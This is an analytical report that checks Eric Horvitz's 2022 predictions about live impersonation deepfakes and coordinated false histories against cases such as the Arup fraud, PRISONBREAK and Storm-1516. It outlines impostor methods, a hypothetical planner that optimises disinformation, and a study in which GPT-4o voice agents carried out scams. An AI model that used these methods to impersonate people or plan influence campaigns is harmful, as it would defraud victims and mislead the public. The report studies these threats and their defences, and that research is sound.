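# Eric Horvitz's 2022 forecast of interactive and compositional deepfakes, checked against events

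## What Horvitz predicted in 2022 and how the predictions can be scored

A deepfake is an audio recording, image or video that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it seems to show a real person or event. Most deepfakes that reached the public before 2022 were clips that someone finished and then posted. In 2022 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, predicted two kinds that would go further. An interactive deepfake impersonates someone by voice or video and responds live to the people it is deceiving. A compositional deepfake is a planned set of fakes, spread over time and combined with real or staged events to tell one false story.

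Horvitz holds a doctorate and a medical degree from Stanford, has worked at Microsoft for more than thirty years and is its chief scientific officer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report he co-wrote, describes how a team he led prototyped an early form of content provenance, which attaches to a media file a signed record of its origin and edits. That work grew into C2PA, the main provenance standard, and he recommends provenance as one remedy for the dangers he predicts. So he knows the problem well but also has a stake in it. By his own account, he was worried about deepfakes before the provenance work began. He told Mathews (2023) in a Fortune interview, *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*, that he showed deepfakes in January 2019 to Tony Hall, then head of the BBC, who "had to sit down".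 He traced the provenance work to that meeting.

### The state of the art in September 2022

By September 2022, researchers had separately built most of the components of a live impostor. Face2Face, by Justus Thies and colleagues, tracked a person's expressions with an ordinary camera and transferred them in real time to someone else's face in an existing video. Sercan Arik and colleagues had shown in 2018 that a neural network could copy a voice from a few samples, and a 2020 system by Thies and others animated a face from speech alone. Combining them into one convincing person was harder. When Horvitz's paper came out, the technology news site The Decoder reported that deepfake systems mostly just swapped faces, and that the illusion failed when the person turned their head or made a strong expression.

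People were already using deepfakes to deceive others in 2022. In March, weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a crude video circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to call for surrender. It was a single clip that viewers could not interact with. In August, news outlets reported that scammers had used a deepfake to impersonate an executive of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on video calls.

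### Testimony, paper and interview

Horvitz set out his predictions in three places over ten months. The earliest is his written testimony to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Horvitz, 2022), dated 3 May 2022. Most of it is about hacking, with deepfakes discussed at the end. Horvitz expected "the persuasive interleaving of deepfakes with unfolding events" and live impostors, controlled at first by a person. In about three sentences, he outlined both the compositional and the interactive deepfakes of his later forecast, without using those terms.

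Horvitz introduced the terms "interactive" and "compositional" deepfakes in a paper he put online in September 2022 and presented that November at the International Conference on Multimodal Interaction, a meeting of researchers who build systems that handle speech, gaze and gesture together. He began by observing that in five years deepfakes had gone from laboratory demonstrations to regular use in disinformation. The paper added to his testimony a hypothetical planner, adversarial generative explanation (AGE), which would search for the most persuasive false explanation of events and plan the fakes to support it. The defences he listed included stronger journalism, media literacy, provenance, watermarks, regulation and "authenticity challenges", which are questions or tests to check whether a person on a live call is who they seem to be. VentureBeat reported another researcher's everyday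 example of an interactive deepfake, a scammer who calls your grandmother and looks and sounds exactly like you.

The interview followed in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. In The Atlantic's *Conspiracy Theories Have a New Best Friend* (2023), Horvitz described synthetic histories, the false accounts that compositional deepfakes support, as "deepfakes on a timeline intermixed with real events to build a story". He emphasized speed, saying that propagandists used to try things out by intuition and could now iterate "with more surgical precision on manipulating minds". Before the paper, in an introduction to Microsoft's annual security report (2021), he had already warned that online platforms let hostile actors "experiment, monitor, iterate, and optimize" their campaigns. The Atlantic article's most vivid scenarios are a backdated archive that blames a laboratory for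 bird flu and a fabricated case that the 2024 US election was stolen. Both are in the magazine's words and are not quotations from Horvitz, so they should not count toward his score.

Horvitz has returned to the subject several times since, and his position has shifted a little. In April 2023 he told Mathews that disinformation, manipulation and impersonation were perhaps what concerned him most about the new AI models. In *Together*, Horvitz (2024) wrote that no single solution exists and that provenance and watermarks can both be manipulated. In January 2026 Young and colleagues, including Horvitz, described the two kinds of deepfake as "futuristic capabilities on the horizon" in 2022. They judged that AI was now "paving the way" for live impersonation of anyone, but wrote that compositional deepfakes "will surface", which places them in the future. That judgment is notable because Horvitz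 shared it, but it is one line in a list of expected trends and much weaker evidence than a search for cases would be. The group also gave AI detectors a supporting role, while insisting that no detector can be fully reliable.

Horvitz's forecast changed most clearly on what he calls a post-epistemic world, where people cannot tell fact from fiction. In 2022 he feared such a world would come about without mitigations of any kind. In an undated statement for Microsoft's *Project Provenance*, he fears it will come about without "accessible, human-centered provenance tools", which narrows the condition to the remedy he helped to invent. He doesn't present that remedy as sufficient, however. In a February 2026 talk, reported in The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026), he noted that viewers of a validated video must still decide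 what to believe, and that engineers have to attack the verification tools to find their weaknesses.

### The seven claims

The testimony and the paper contain seven claims that differ enough to need separate grades. Words in quotation marks are Horvitz's.

1. Puppeteered impostors, which a person drives, will appear in teleconferences. The testimony has "compelling, interactive imposters" under "a human controller", with natural head pose, facial expressions and speech. Horizon: "soon".
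2. Automated impostors, which software drives, will "engage autonomously in persuasive real-time conversations" over audio and video. Between these and the puppets lies a mixed-initiative kind, in which software does the talking and a person stands ready to take over. Horizon: "looking further out", and even then only something "we may have to face".
3. Someone will slip a fake briefly into a live meeting, or show a dead leader as alive. Horizon: none of its own.
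4. Compositional deepfakes will combine sets of fakes with "observed, expected, and engineered world events". An engineered event is one that the plotters cause so that a false story looks true. They may also use pre-positioning, which means placing false material somewhere obscure in advance, for "discovery" when events make it useful. Horizon: something "we can expect to come into practice", with no date.
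5. AGE systems will guide the making of synthetic histories, which people can already build by hand. Horizon: "may one day".
6. Neither people nor pattern-recognition software will reliably spot deepfakes. As ForkLog's *Microsoft researcher warns that deepfakes pose a growing threat* reported, Horvitz traced the problem to generative adversarial networks, in which a program that makes fakes competes with one that tries to catch them. Improvement in the catcher therefore trains the maker. Horizon: "in the long-term", according to the testimony.
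7. Interactive and compositional deepfakes will move society closer to a post-epistemic world. Horizon: a generation or two, since he feared it for "our children and grandchildren", and only "in the absence of mitigations".

### Scoring claims without dates or probabilities

None of the seven predictions has a date or a probability, so a score can show which of the things Horvitz described have appeared, but not whether he was well calibrated. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Horvitz had given an 80% chance that a puppeteered impostor would deceive a company by the end of 2025, he would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it didn't. The score can't be computed without p, and without a deadline o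 can never be set to 0, because an AGE system that "may one day" exist could still arrive in 2060.

The post-epistemic claim is even harder to score because it is conditional on an "absence of mitigations". Mitigations were not entirely absent when Horvitz wrote, since C2PA had released its first specification in January 2022, eight months before the paper. If people continue to tell fact from fiction tolerably well, he can fairly answer that the defences worked. The phrase "closer to" also indicates a direction but no threshold. Horvitz also wanted the warning to change behaviour, so he addressed it to the researchers who build these systems and urged them to work on safeguards.

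A prediction counts as fulfilled only if a documented case from after September 2022 has the feature that distinguished the prediction from what already existed.

| Claim | What existed by September 2022 | What later evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Puppeteered impostors | Live face re-enactment; reports of a fake Binance executive | A new case of a fake person who responds to the target live on a call |
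| 2. Automated impostors | Cloned voices and animated faces, as separate tools | A deceptive live conversation with no person steering it |
| 3. Brief or impossible appearances | Pre-recorded clips | A fake inside a genuine live meeting, or a dead leader passed off as living |
| 4. Compositional deepfakes | Single clips, such as the Zelensky video | Several fakes, planned as a set and tied to real or staged events |
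| 5. AGE systems | False histories that people planned by hand | Software that chooses the false story and plans the fakes |
| 6. Failure of detection | Face swaps with visible flaws | People and detectors both failing on realistic material |
| 7. Post-epistemic world | Some people dismissing real footage as fake | A broad, measurable loss of the ability to tell fact from fiction |

The scoring separates capability, malicious use and social effect, because none of them guarantees the next. The Zelensky video showed that the capability existed and that someone would use it with hostile intent, but Ukraine kept fighting. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, told The Atlantic that he had found no evidence that conspiracy beliefs grew alongside social media. He argued that people accept false stories because the stories fit what they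 already believe or come from a source they trust. Alice Marwick, a media scholar at the University of North Carolina, argued in the same article that focusing on the fake distracts from why a lie resonates. If they are right, every mechanism on the list could come into use and the seventh claim could still prove false.

Each prediction receives one of four grades. "Occurred" means that the evidence shows the prediction's whole distinguishing feature. "Occurred in part" means that the evidence shows only some of it or leaves the method in doubt. "Not yet seen" means that no case has been documented, which doesn't prove that none has occurred, since a perfect deception would leave nothing to document. "Cannot be tested" means that no observation could count against the claim. The grades are based on incidents and studies up to the end of 2025, and evidence from 2026 is used only to describe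 the current situation.

Under this rule, the Binance reports don't count as a hit for Horvitz. They describe something very like the impostor in the first claim, but they date from August 2022, and the paper was published in September. If the starting date were the Senate testimony in May, the same case could count as a hit within four months. The September date is more cautious, because the full forecast appeared only with the paper, when the Binance story was already public. If Horvitz was right, the later date should make little difference to his score, because a threat of the kind he described should have produced more than one case.

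## Live impersonation on calls and in video meetings

*On the Horizon* (Horvitz, 2022) describes an impostor that a human operator puppeteers using live transfer of facial expressions, as in Face2Face, and voice conversion. The conversion software keeps the operator's words and timing but changes the voice to the target's. Because the operator decides what to say, the impostor can respond to whatever the victim asks.

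All of this has to happen fast enough for conversation. Video at 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame, and Horvitz noted that the 2020 system for animating a face from speech needed only 5 milliseconds on a single graphics card. Voice conversion is harder to speed up, because the software must receive part of a sound before it can recreate it. The International Telecommunication Union advises keeping the one-way delay on a call below about 150 milliseconds and treats more than 400 as unacceptable. In September 2025 NCC Group, a security company, demonstrated live voice conversion on a laptop with a delay of about half a second, which is noticeable but which a victim could easily blame on a bad connection.

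A person can drive only one such puppet at a time, so Horvitz thought automation would increase the scale of impersonation. The simplest automated impostor he described says little more than hello and goodbye, and nods, laughs or claps when software detects that others on the call are doing so. A more capable one listens for triggers, such as a call for a vote, and produces a suitable reply. A mixed-initiative impostor would alert a human operator on standby when the conversation became complicated or someone seemed confused.

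Group conversation is especially hard to automate. On a two-person call, a pause usually means that it is the other side's turn. In a meeting of six, the software must also work out who was speaking to whom, whether the speaker has finished, and which of the others is about to answer. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation*, found that speakers of ten languages answered yes-or-no questions after about 200 milliseconds on average. To reply that quickly, the software has to predict when a turn will end and weigh the risk of interrupting against the risk of an odd silence. Horvitz published on this problem with Dan Bohus in 2011.

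### The Arup fraud

The case most often cited as a live deepfake avoided the problem of turn-taking. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, joined a video meeting with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police told Kong (*‘Everyone looked real’*) that everyone else in the meeting was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$26 million. Arup later confirmed to Prakash (2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*) that the scammers had used fake voices and images.

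Police concluded that the employee had been watching a recording. Hong Kong Free Press reported that Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, said the scammers had prepared the videos in advance from material on YouTube and there was no dialogue with the victim. Hong Kong's security secretary repeated this in June 2024 in a written reply to a legislator (the government's *LCQ9*). He added that the scammers ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Another officer, Tyler Chan, told The Standard that a recording could be enough because subordinates rarely interrupt their superiors, and a scammer who claims to be busy can leave before anyone asks a question.

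Part of the fraud may still have been live. Police said the scammers also used "one-to-one" video conferences with Hong Kong staff, according to The Standard, but did not indicate that a fake face responded to anyone on those calls. Baron Chan told Kong that scammers in earlier cases had tricked people in one-on-one video calls. Those calls may not have involved deepfakes, because the government counted only one deepfake fraud before the Arup case, in which a gang used face-swapping software to apply for online loans in other people's names.

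Hong Kong police reached a similar conclusion about a second company fraud. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake finance chief, who ordered a transfer of almost HK$4 million. Police believed the scammer had played altered footage. If they were right, the case suggests that a scam needs little conversation when the victim expects only to receive orders.

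### Calls on which the impostor talked back

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive spoke by phone with someone impersonating the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reported that the executive first received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition, apparently sent by Vigna from an unfamiliar number. The impostor then called, explained the new number and asked for help with a currency hedge. He spoke with Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The account comes from anonymous insiders, and Ferrari declined to comment. A person could have imitated the accent, but the mechanical intonation suggests that software generated the voice.

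Impostors have also succeeded by phone. In February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Investigators suspected that the callers had used a cloned voice.

The most prominent video case is a September 2024 call to Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed to arrange a Zoom call. Senate aides said in a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2024) that the caller's voice and appearance matched Kuleba's. Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation* quoted a notice in which the Senate's security office noted the operation's "technical sophistication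 and believability". The impostor asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, adding "I need to know your answer", and tried to get him to comment on the coming election. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call.

That exchange was live, but it is less certain that the caller used a deepfake. The aides' account says only that he was "probably" using one, and Kuleba was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible. Such pranksters did not need AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2024) catalogued hoax calls to national leaders and attributed most to the Russian duo Vovan and Lexus, who have been making them since 2014. When a fake Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with several European mayors in 2022, the manipulation was largely low-tech, according to Human Rights Watch (2022).

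The same dispute continued in July 2026, when the duo fooled Greece's national security adviser on a video call. The Greek prime minister's office blamed "highly advanced artificial intelligence technology". Vovan replied that they had simply written to the adviser's office from a Gmail account, according to To Vima's *Russian Pranksters Mock Athens Over Dokos Hoax Call*. Both sides have an interest in their own version, since blaming advanced technology makes the official look less foolish and denying it makes the pranksters look cleverer.

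The evidence for live face-swapping is stronger in romance fraud, where the face usually belongs to nobody the victim knows. In April 2024 Wired described how the "Yahoo Boys", a loose network of scammers based largely in Nigeria, changed their faces during video calls with victims. The scammers had shared footage of this online. That October, Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance scam that had taken about US$46 million from men across Asia. According to police, members of the gang used deepfakes to appear as attractive women when victims asked for a video call. Horvitz had forecast that people would control false faces in real time like this, though he mainly imagined impostors who copied particular people.

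Impostors in remote job interviews were already a known problem when Horvitz's paper came out. In June 2022 the FBI warned of applicants whose lip movements did not match their speech. In early 2025 Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of the security start-up Vidoc, published a recording of an interview with a candidate whose face appeared to be digitally altered and who would not hold a hand in front of it.

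### The Rubio messages

Some well-known impersonations were not live. In June 2025 someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) reported that the approaches came by text, the messaging app Signal and voicemail. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the targets, according to the Reuters account in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Because voicemail is one-way, the incident is evidence of voice cloning but not of an interactive deepfake.

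An earlier impersonation of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, comes closer. Lee reported that some people who took calls heard a voice like hers, but nobody has established whether AI produced it. In May 2025, the FBI described a wider campaign in which impersonators used texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport with targets before trying to get into their accounts. CyberScoop reported that the FBI later traced such impersonations of officials back to 2023.

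### Software that talks unaided

Claim 2 requires a deceptive live conversation with no person steering it. Older voice assistants were too slow for this because they used three separate programs to transcribe each remark, write a reply and read it aloud. OpenAI said in May 2024 that its new model, GPT-4o, did all three and answered in 320 milliseconds on average, compared with seconds for the earlier system. Kyutai, a laboratory in Paris, released a model that year that could listen while it talked. By August 2025 developers could connect OpenAI's speech model directly to telephone lines. OpenAI restricts its models to preset voices, which makes them poor tools for imitating a particular person, but separate voice-cloning software has no such limit.

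In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Richard Fang, Dylan Bowman and Daniel Kang tested whether such a system could run a fraud from start to finish. Their agents used GPT-4o to talk to a victim while operating a web browser. They succeeded in 36% of attempts, ranging from 20% for bank transfers to 60% for stealing Gmail passwords, at an average cost of 75 cents. The researchers played the victims and acted gullible, so the experiment shows that the software could carry out the steps but gives little evidence of how many real people it would persuade. The agents used stock voices and did not imitate anyone in particular.

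There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In September 2024 Sam Mitrovic, a technology consultant, described a call from someone claiming to be Google support. He concluded that the caller was software because its pronunciation and spacing were too perfect, but this was only his inference. None of the impersonations of named people described above is known to have run without a human operator. Police and reporters can seldom tell whether a person or a program was speaking. A mixed-initiative impostor would be even harder to identify, because a person would take over when the software was most likely to be detected.

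### A fake inside a genuine meeting

In the first half of claim 3, Horvitz imagined a narrower trick, in which someone could match a participant's background and replace that person on screen just long enough to agree to a proposal or cast a vote. The others would have good reason to trust what they saw, because they had been talking to the real person a minute earlier. Neither Hong Kong meeting qualifies, since the scammers staged both from the beginning.

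The technology for altering live video is advancing, and Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, is working on it. TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* (2026) covers an October 2026 filing for software that listens for chosen words in a broadcast, replaces them according to the viewer's age, location or language, and adjusts the speaker's lips to hide the edit. Microsoft presents it as a way to clean up and translate broadcasts. A patent filing doesn't show that a product exists, or that anyone has used one to deceive people in a meeting.

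### What the loss figures leave out

The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints as "AI related", with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. According to PPC Land, the label covers any complaint that refers to AI, so it combines live impersonation with fake advertisements and chatbot messages.

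About $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Live impersonation seems likelier in business email compromise, where criminals pose as executives or suppliers, and in romance scams. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) put AI-related losses at just over $30 million for business email compromise and $19 million for romance scams, about 1% and 2% of all losses in those categories. These figures may understate AI-related losses, since many victims never learn that a voice or face was synthetic. They may also overstate losses from live deepfakes, because much of the AI involved may have been used only to write messages.

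Hong Kong's figures describe individual cases but are just as hard to interpret. Police there had recorded only three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024, and the Arup case accounted for nearly all of the money lost. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the largest fraud of any kind in the first nine months of 2025 cost the victim HK$145 million and involved a deepfake of an acquaintance, but it does not specify whether the fake was live. Despite that loss, the city's total fraud losses fell by 11% in 2025, to HK$8.1 billion, according to China Daily (2026).

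### Authenticity challenges

Horvitz proposed giving people on important calls "tests of competency and knowledge". The Ferrari executive's question about the book was almost exactly this kind of test. It worked because the answer was recent and private, so a perfect copy of Vigna's voice would not have helped. But a criminal who has read the victim's messages may know the answer. The person posing as Wiles, for example, seemed to have obtained the contacts from her phone.

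Physical challenges test the software instead of the operator's knowledge. Hong Kong police advise asking a suspicious caller to turn their head in different directions. Govind Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *GOTCHA*, tested eight challenges against live face-swapping software and found that all of them visibly degraded the fake. Human judges who watched the responses achieved an AUC of 88.6%, which is the probability that they would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. An automated scorer reached 80.1%. Mittal's group also studied phone calls in *PITCH* (2024), using tasks such as whispering. Listeners judged 72.6% of a difficult set of recordings correctly on their own and 84.5% with help from a detector.

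Those results are good enough for checking a call that already seems suspicious, but not for screening every call. If one call in a thousand is fake and mistakes are equally common on real and fake calls, a test with 84.5% accuracy would raise about 155 false alarms per thousand calls and catch, on average, less than one fake. Physical tests will also become less reliable as face-swapping improves, though that improvement won't help an impersonator answer a question about a book.

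Horvitz also suggested stronger identity checks for admission to online meetings. These would not have protected Arup, because the scammers hosted the meeting. Almost any question would have exposed the video as a recording, but the employee would have had to interrupt someone who appeared to be the chief financial officer. Calling back on a known number avoids that confrontation. The Arup employee checked with head office only after sending the money. A rule that no one may approve a large transfer without such a call probably protects a company better than training staff to spot fake faces.

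### Grades for claims 1 to 3

The puppeteered impostors predicted in Claim 1 have appeared. Romance scammers and job applicants have used false faces on live video, and the Ferrari caller imitated a particular executive's voice live. Investigators have not yet confirmed a case in which someone copied both the face and voice of a well-known person in a live exchange. The prediction was fairly safe, given the FBI's warning three months before the paper.

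Claim 2, which forecast automated impostors, has come true in part. Software can now carry on a deceptive voice conversation without human help, but the victims in the clearest demonstration were researchers, and no case described here establishes that an unaided program impersonated a specific person to commit fraud.

Claim 3, as far as it concerns a brief substitution in a genuine meeting: not yet seen.

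## False histories built from coordinated fakes

The people behind a compositional deepfake want to convince a whole population of a false explanation for events, while a live impostor has to fool only the people on one call. Horvitz argued that a false history made to fit a set of events could explain them more persuasively than the truth.

The plan starts from real events the audience already knows about. Suppose a dam fails in March and the minister responsible resigns in May. The plotters forge a recording of the minister discussing a bribe and a video of workers removing files, and date both to April. They then stage an event, such as a burglary at the contractor's office, that seems to confirm the story. Before releasing it widely, they test versions on small groups, much as online advertisers do, and they may tailor different stories to different populations. Afterwards they watch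 how people react and revise the history by adding fakes anywhere on the timeline or staging more events. If people only need to believe the story for a few hours, the plotters might also cut power or communications to slow down fact-checkers.

Anyone can ask why nobody saw a backdated recording when it was supposedly made. Plotters can avoid this problem by pre-positioning fakes, which means publishing them in advance. If they plant several versions, they can later promote the one that fits events and delete the others. Horvitz took his example from a Microsoft report on the war in Ukraine. In November 2021, a false claim linking US-funded laboratories in Ukraine to biological weapons appeared on YouTube in an episode of a Russian television series. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded, ten news sites under Russian control or influence cited it as a finding "from last year". This part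 of the method needed only a video with an old date, so it predates generative AI. It also predates the forecast, so it can't count as a hit.

### The strike on Evin Prison

The closest match to the plan is a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that tried to incite Iranians to overthrow their government. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, named it PRISONBREAK in *We Say You Want a Revolution*. The accounts date from 2023 but were almost idle until January 2025. They were busiest during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran that June. Their most successful fake accompanied an Israeli air strike on Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners.

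| Tehran time, 23 June 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account first mentions an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another posts an AI-made video that seems to show a bomb hitting the entrance |
| 12:06 | The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found appears on X |
| 12:09 | An account in the network claims to have heard the explosions |
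| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network begins urging residents to go to the prison and free the inmates |

Several international news outlets republished the 12:05 video as real, and Israel's foreign minister reposted it. BBC Persian later flagged it as fabricated. The calls to march failed. One post, which included a second, more polished video, drew 46,000 views, but the others got almost no response, and Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

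The bombing was real, but the video of it was fake. The false history was the larger story that the Iranian state was collapsing and its people were already in revolt. On 15 June the network posted apparently AI-made footage of crowds at cash machines. The next day it shared a screenshot of a BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country, and claimed that the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes. The BBC told Fittarelli and colleagues that it had never published the article. The supposed deletion served the same purpose as a backdated file, because it explained why nobody could find the original. A fake BBC bulletin later included the network's video of the Evin strike, so one fake appeared to support another.

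Much of the rest consisted of cheap fakes, meaning deceptions that don't need AI. Accounts took other people's footage of neighbourhoods chanting against Iran's supreme leader, cropped it and claimed to have filmed it nearby. In at least one video, someone seems to have laid chanting from a Voice of America clip over unrelated pictures.

Fittarelli and colleagues thought the network's most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one, but they could not attribute it conclusively. They rated the likelihood of US involvement as medium-high and that of any other government's involvement as low. Their main argument is that an outsider could hardly have prepared such material without knowing about the strikes in advance. The timing alone does not settle this, because the video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and by mid-2025 commercial software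 could generate a short clip in minutes. The researchers conceded that a professional group could conceivably have worked that fast. Their case is strengthened by the second video, which was professionally edited and posted within an hour of the last strike, and by the network's working hours, which fit a Middle Eastern office day.

If Israel ran the network, the strike was what Horvitz called an "expected" event, one the plotters knew was coming. It was an engineered event only if someone bombed the prison partly to make the story look true, and nothing published shows that. The operators did try to engineer the uprising.

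### Storm-1516

Storm-1516, a Russian operation, has run for longer and reached far more people. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) attributes 77 campaigns to it. VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, analysed all 77, which ran from August 2023 to early March 2025. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine or its leaders, and at least 20 targeted elections in Europe and the United States.

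The operators usually start with a throwaway account (45 of the 77 cases), often one belonging to a supposed whistle-blower with a video to share. In at least half of the cases, they then placed the story as an article in a news outlet, most often in Africa or the Middle East. This hides its Russian origin and gives others a respectable source to cite. The agency believes that the operators pay for these articles. At least seven carried a label such as "sponsored", and one South African site admitted taking about €620. Pro-Russian influencers, paid accounts and a network of nearly 300 websites then spread the story. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, runs the websites, many of which pose as local newspapers.

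The operation later extended its first story with a second. In August 2023 a man calling himself Mohammed Al-Alawi, a fictitious investigative journalist, claimed that President Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian resort. In December a man posing as his brother said that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered Al-Alawi for the report. Egyptian newspapers carried the murder claim, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it. The murder story made the property story more believable, since few people would expect anyone to kill a journalist over a false report. Researchers at Clemson University found the murder story in 35% of the posts on X that mentioned Zelensky over the following 48 hours.

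Neither half of that story is known to have used AI. The earliest synthetic faces and voices that the French agency identified date from February 2024, when Storm-1516 had already run 23 operations. In more than half of the 77 operations, the operators apparently hired people to narrate, play whistle-blowers or act out scenes. One of them, who posed as an employee of the jeweller Cartier in New York, seems to have been a student who had lived in St Petersburg. Other operations relied on simple editing, as in a forged invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti. The agency gave no total for deepfakes but described fake recordings of politicians' voices as rare. The best-known deepfake impersonated a real former pupil to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexual assault. It drew more than five million views on X within 24 hours. Dougan's websites used AI mainly to rewrite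 other outlets' news as filler.

The operators did prepare in advance. In November 2023 an X account in the name of Jules Vincent, supposedly a freelance environmental journalist, began posting about ecology. Twelve days later he released a video alleging that Zelensky and the financier George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. The account dated from 2018. This partly matches the pre-positioning Horvitz imagined, though the operators prepared a false witness rather than false evidence.

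| Part of Horvitz's plan | PRISONBREAK | Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|
| Real events to build on | The war and the prison strike | Elections and the war in Ukraine |
| Several fakes telling one story | Present | Present, sometimes over months |
| False evidence about the past | A BBC article said to have been deleted | Forged documents and testimony |
| Pre-positioning | Dormant accounts, but no stored fakes found | Old accounts and prepared personas, but no stored fakes found |
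| Engineered events | Attempted uprising, which failed | Scenes acted for the camera |
| Tests on small groups | Not shown | Not shown |
| Revision after watching reactions | New themes as the news changed; no sign of measurement | Sequels and replies in character; no sign of measurement |

### Who runs Storm-1516, and what it did in 2026

VIGINUM tied Dougan to the operation in May 2025 but could not confirm press reports that an officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, paid for and coordinated it. Germany went further on 12 December, when it summoned the Russian ambassador. A government spokesman said Germany could "now state definitively" that Russia had used Storm-1516 to influence the German election in February, with the help of a Moscow think tank that the GRU supports (Khera, 2025). The spokesman listed deepfakes, fake news sites and invented witness statements among the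 campaign's methods (*Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage cyberattacks and election interference*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). On 15 December, the European Union put Dougan on its sanctions list.

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reported that the data confirmed the think tank's funding. The data included proofs of payment for the fake websites. Dougan had received these proofs in 2022 and 2023 from an associate whom earlier press reports place in the GRU.

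In February 2026 the same operation produced a fake that follows the plan Horvitz described unusually closely. The US Justice Department had just released nearly three million documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within days a site impersonating the outlet France-Soir carried a fabricated report tying President Emmanuel Macron to Epstein, according to the Kyiv Post's *France Detects Russia-linked Epstein Smear Attempt Against Macron*. Dawn's *France ‘detects bid by Russia’ to link Macron with Epstein* (2026) reported that the posts cited an alleged email exchange between Epstein and a French modelling agent. The real release made the forgery more plausible, because hardly anyone could check whether such emails were among millions of files. The story also carried the name and photograph of a real reporter at Le Parisien. By the time the site went down later that day, it had drawn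 more than a million views, according to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026).

That summer, accounts linked to the operation spread four false stories about the Baltic states, as DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) documented. They again copied the websites and logos of established news outlets.

### Software that would choose the lie

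In every case so far, people seem to have chosen the story. Horvitz imagined giving that job to an AGE system. Its owner would enter recent events, the belief to be spread, a production budget and a time horizon, along with any events that the story had to include. Each candidate history would come with a list of deepfakes to make and events to stage. Horvitz gave no formula, but the search amounts to finding the plan *h* that maximises

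Σ *w*(*g*) × P(group *g* believes the story | *h*), subject to cost(*h*) ≤ *B*,

where the sum runs over the groups in the audience, *w*(*g*) is how much each group matters to the plotters and *B* is the budget. Writing candidate plans is the easier part. The difficulty is estimating P, the chance that a group will believe the story. For this Horvitz proposed a simulator based on psychological research into how people explain events, which would take account of what each group already believes about other people's motives. Once the campaign began, the system would monitor real reactions and search again, adding fakes or staged events where they would help most. He also described a smaller tool for "causal in-painting", which would find the best points in a real sequence of events to insert false ones.

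Language models have since made a crude simulator possible. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Those experiments mostly measured immediate responses to short texts, so they are weak evidence about whether a model could predict who would believe a false history that unfolds over months.

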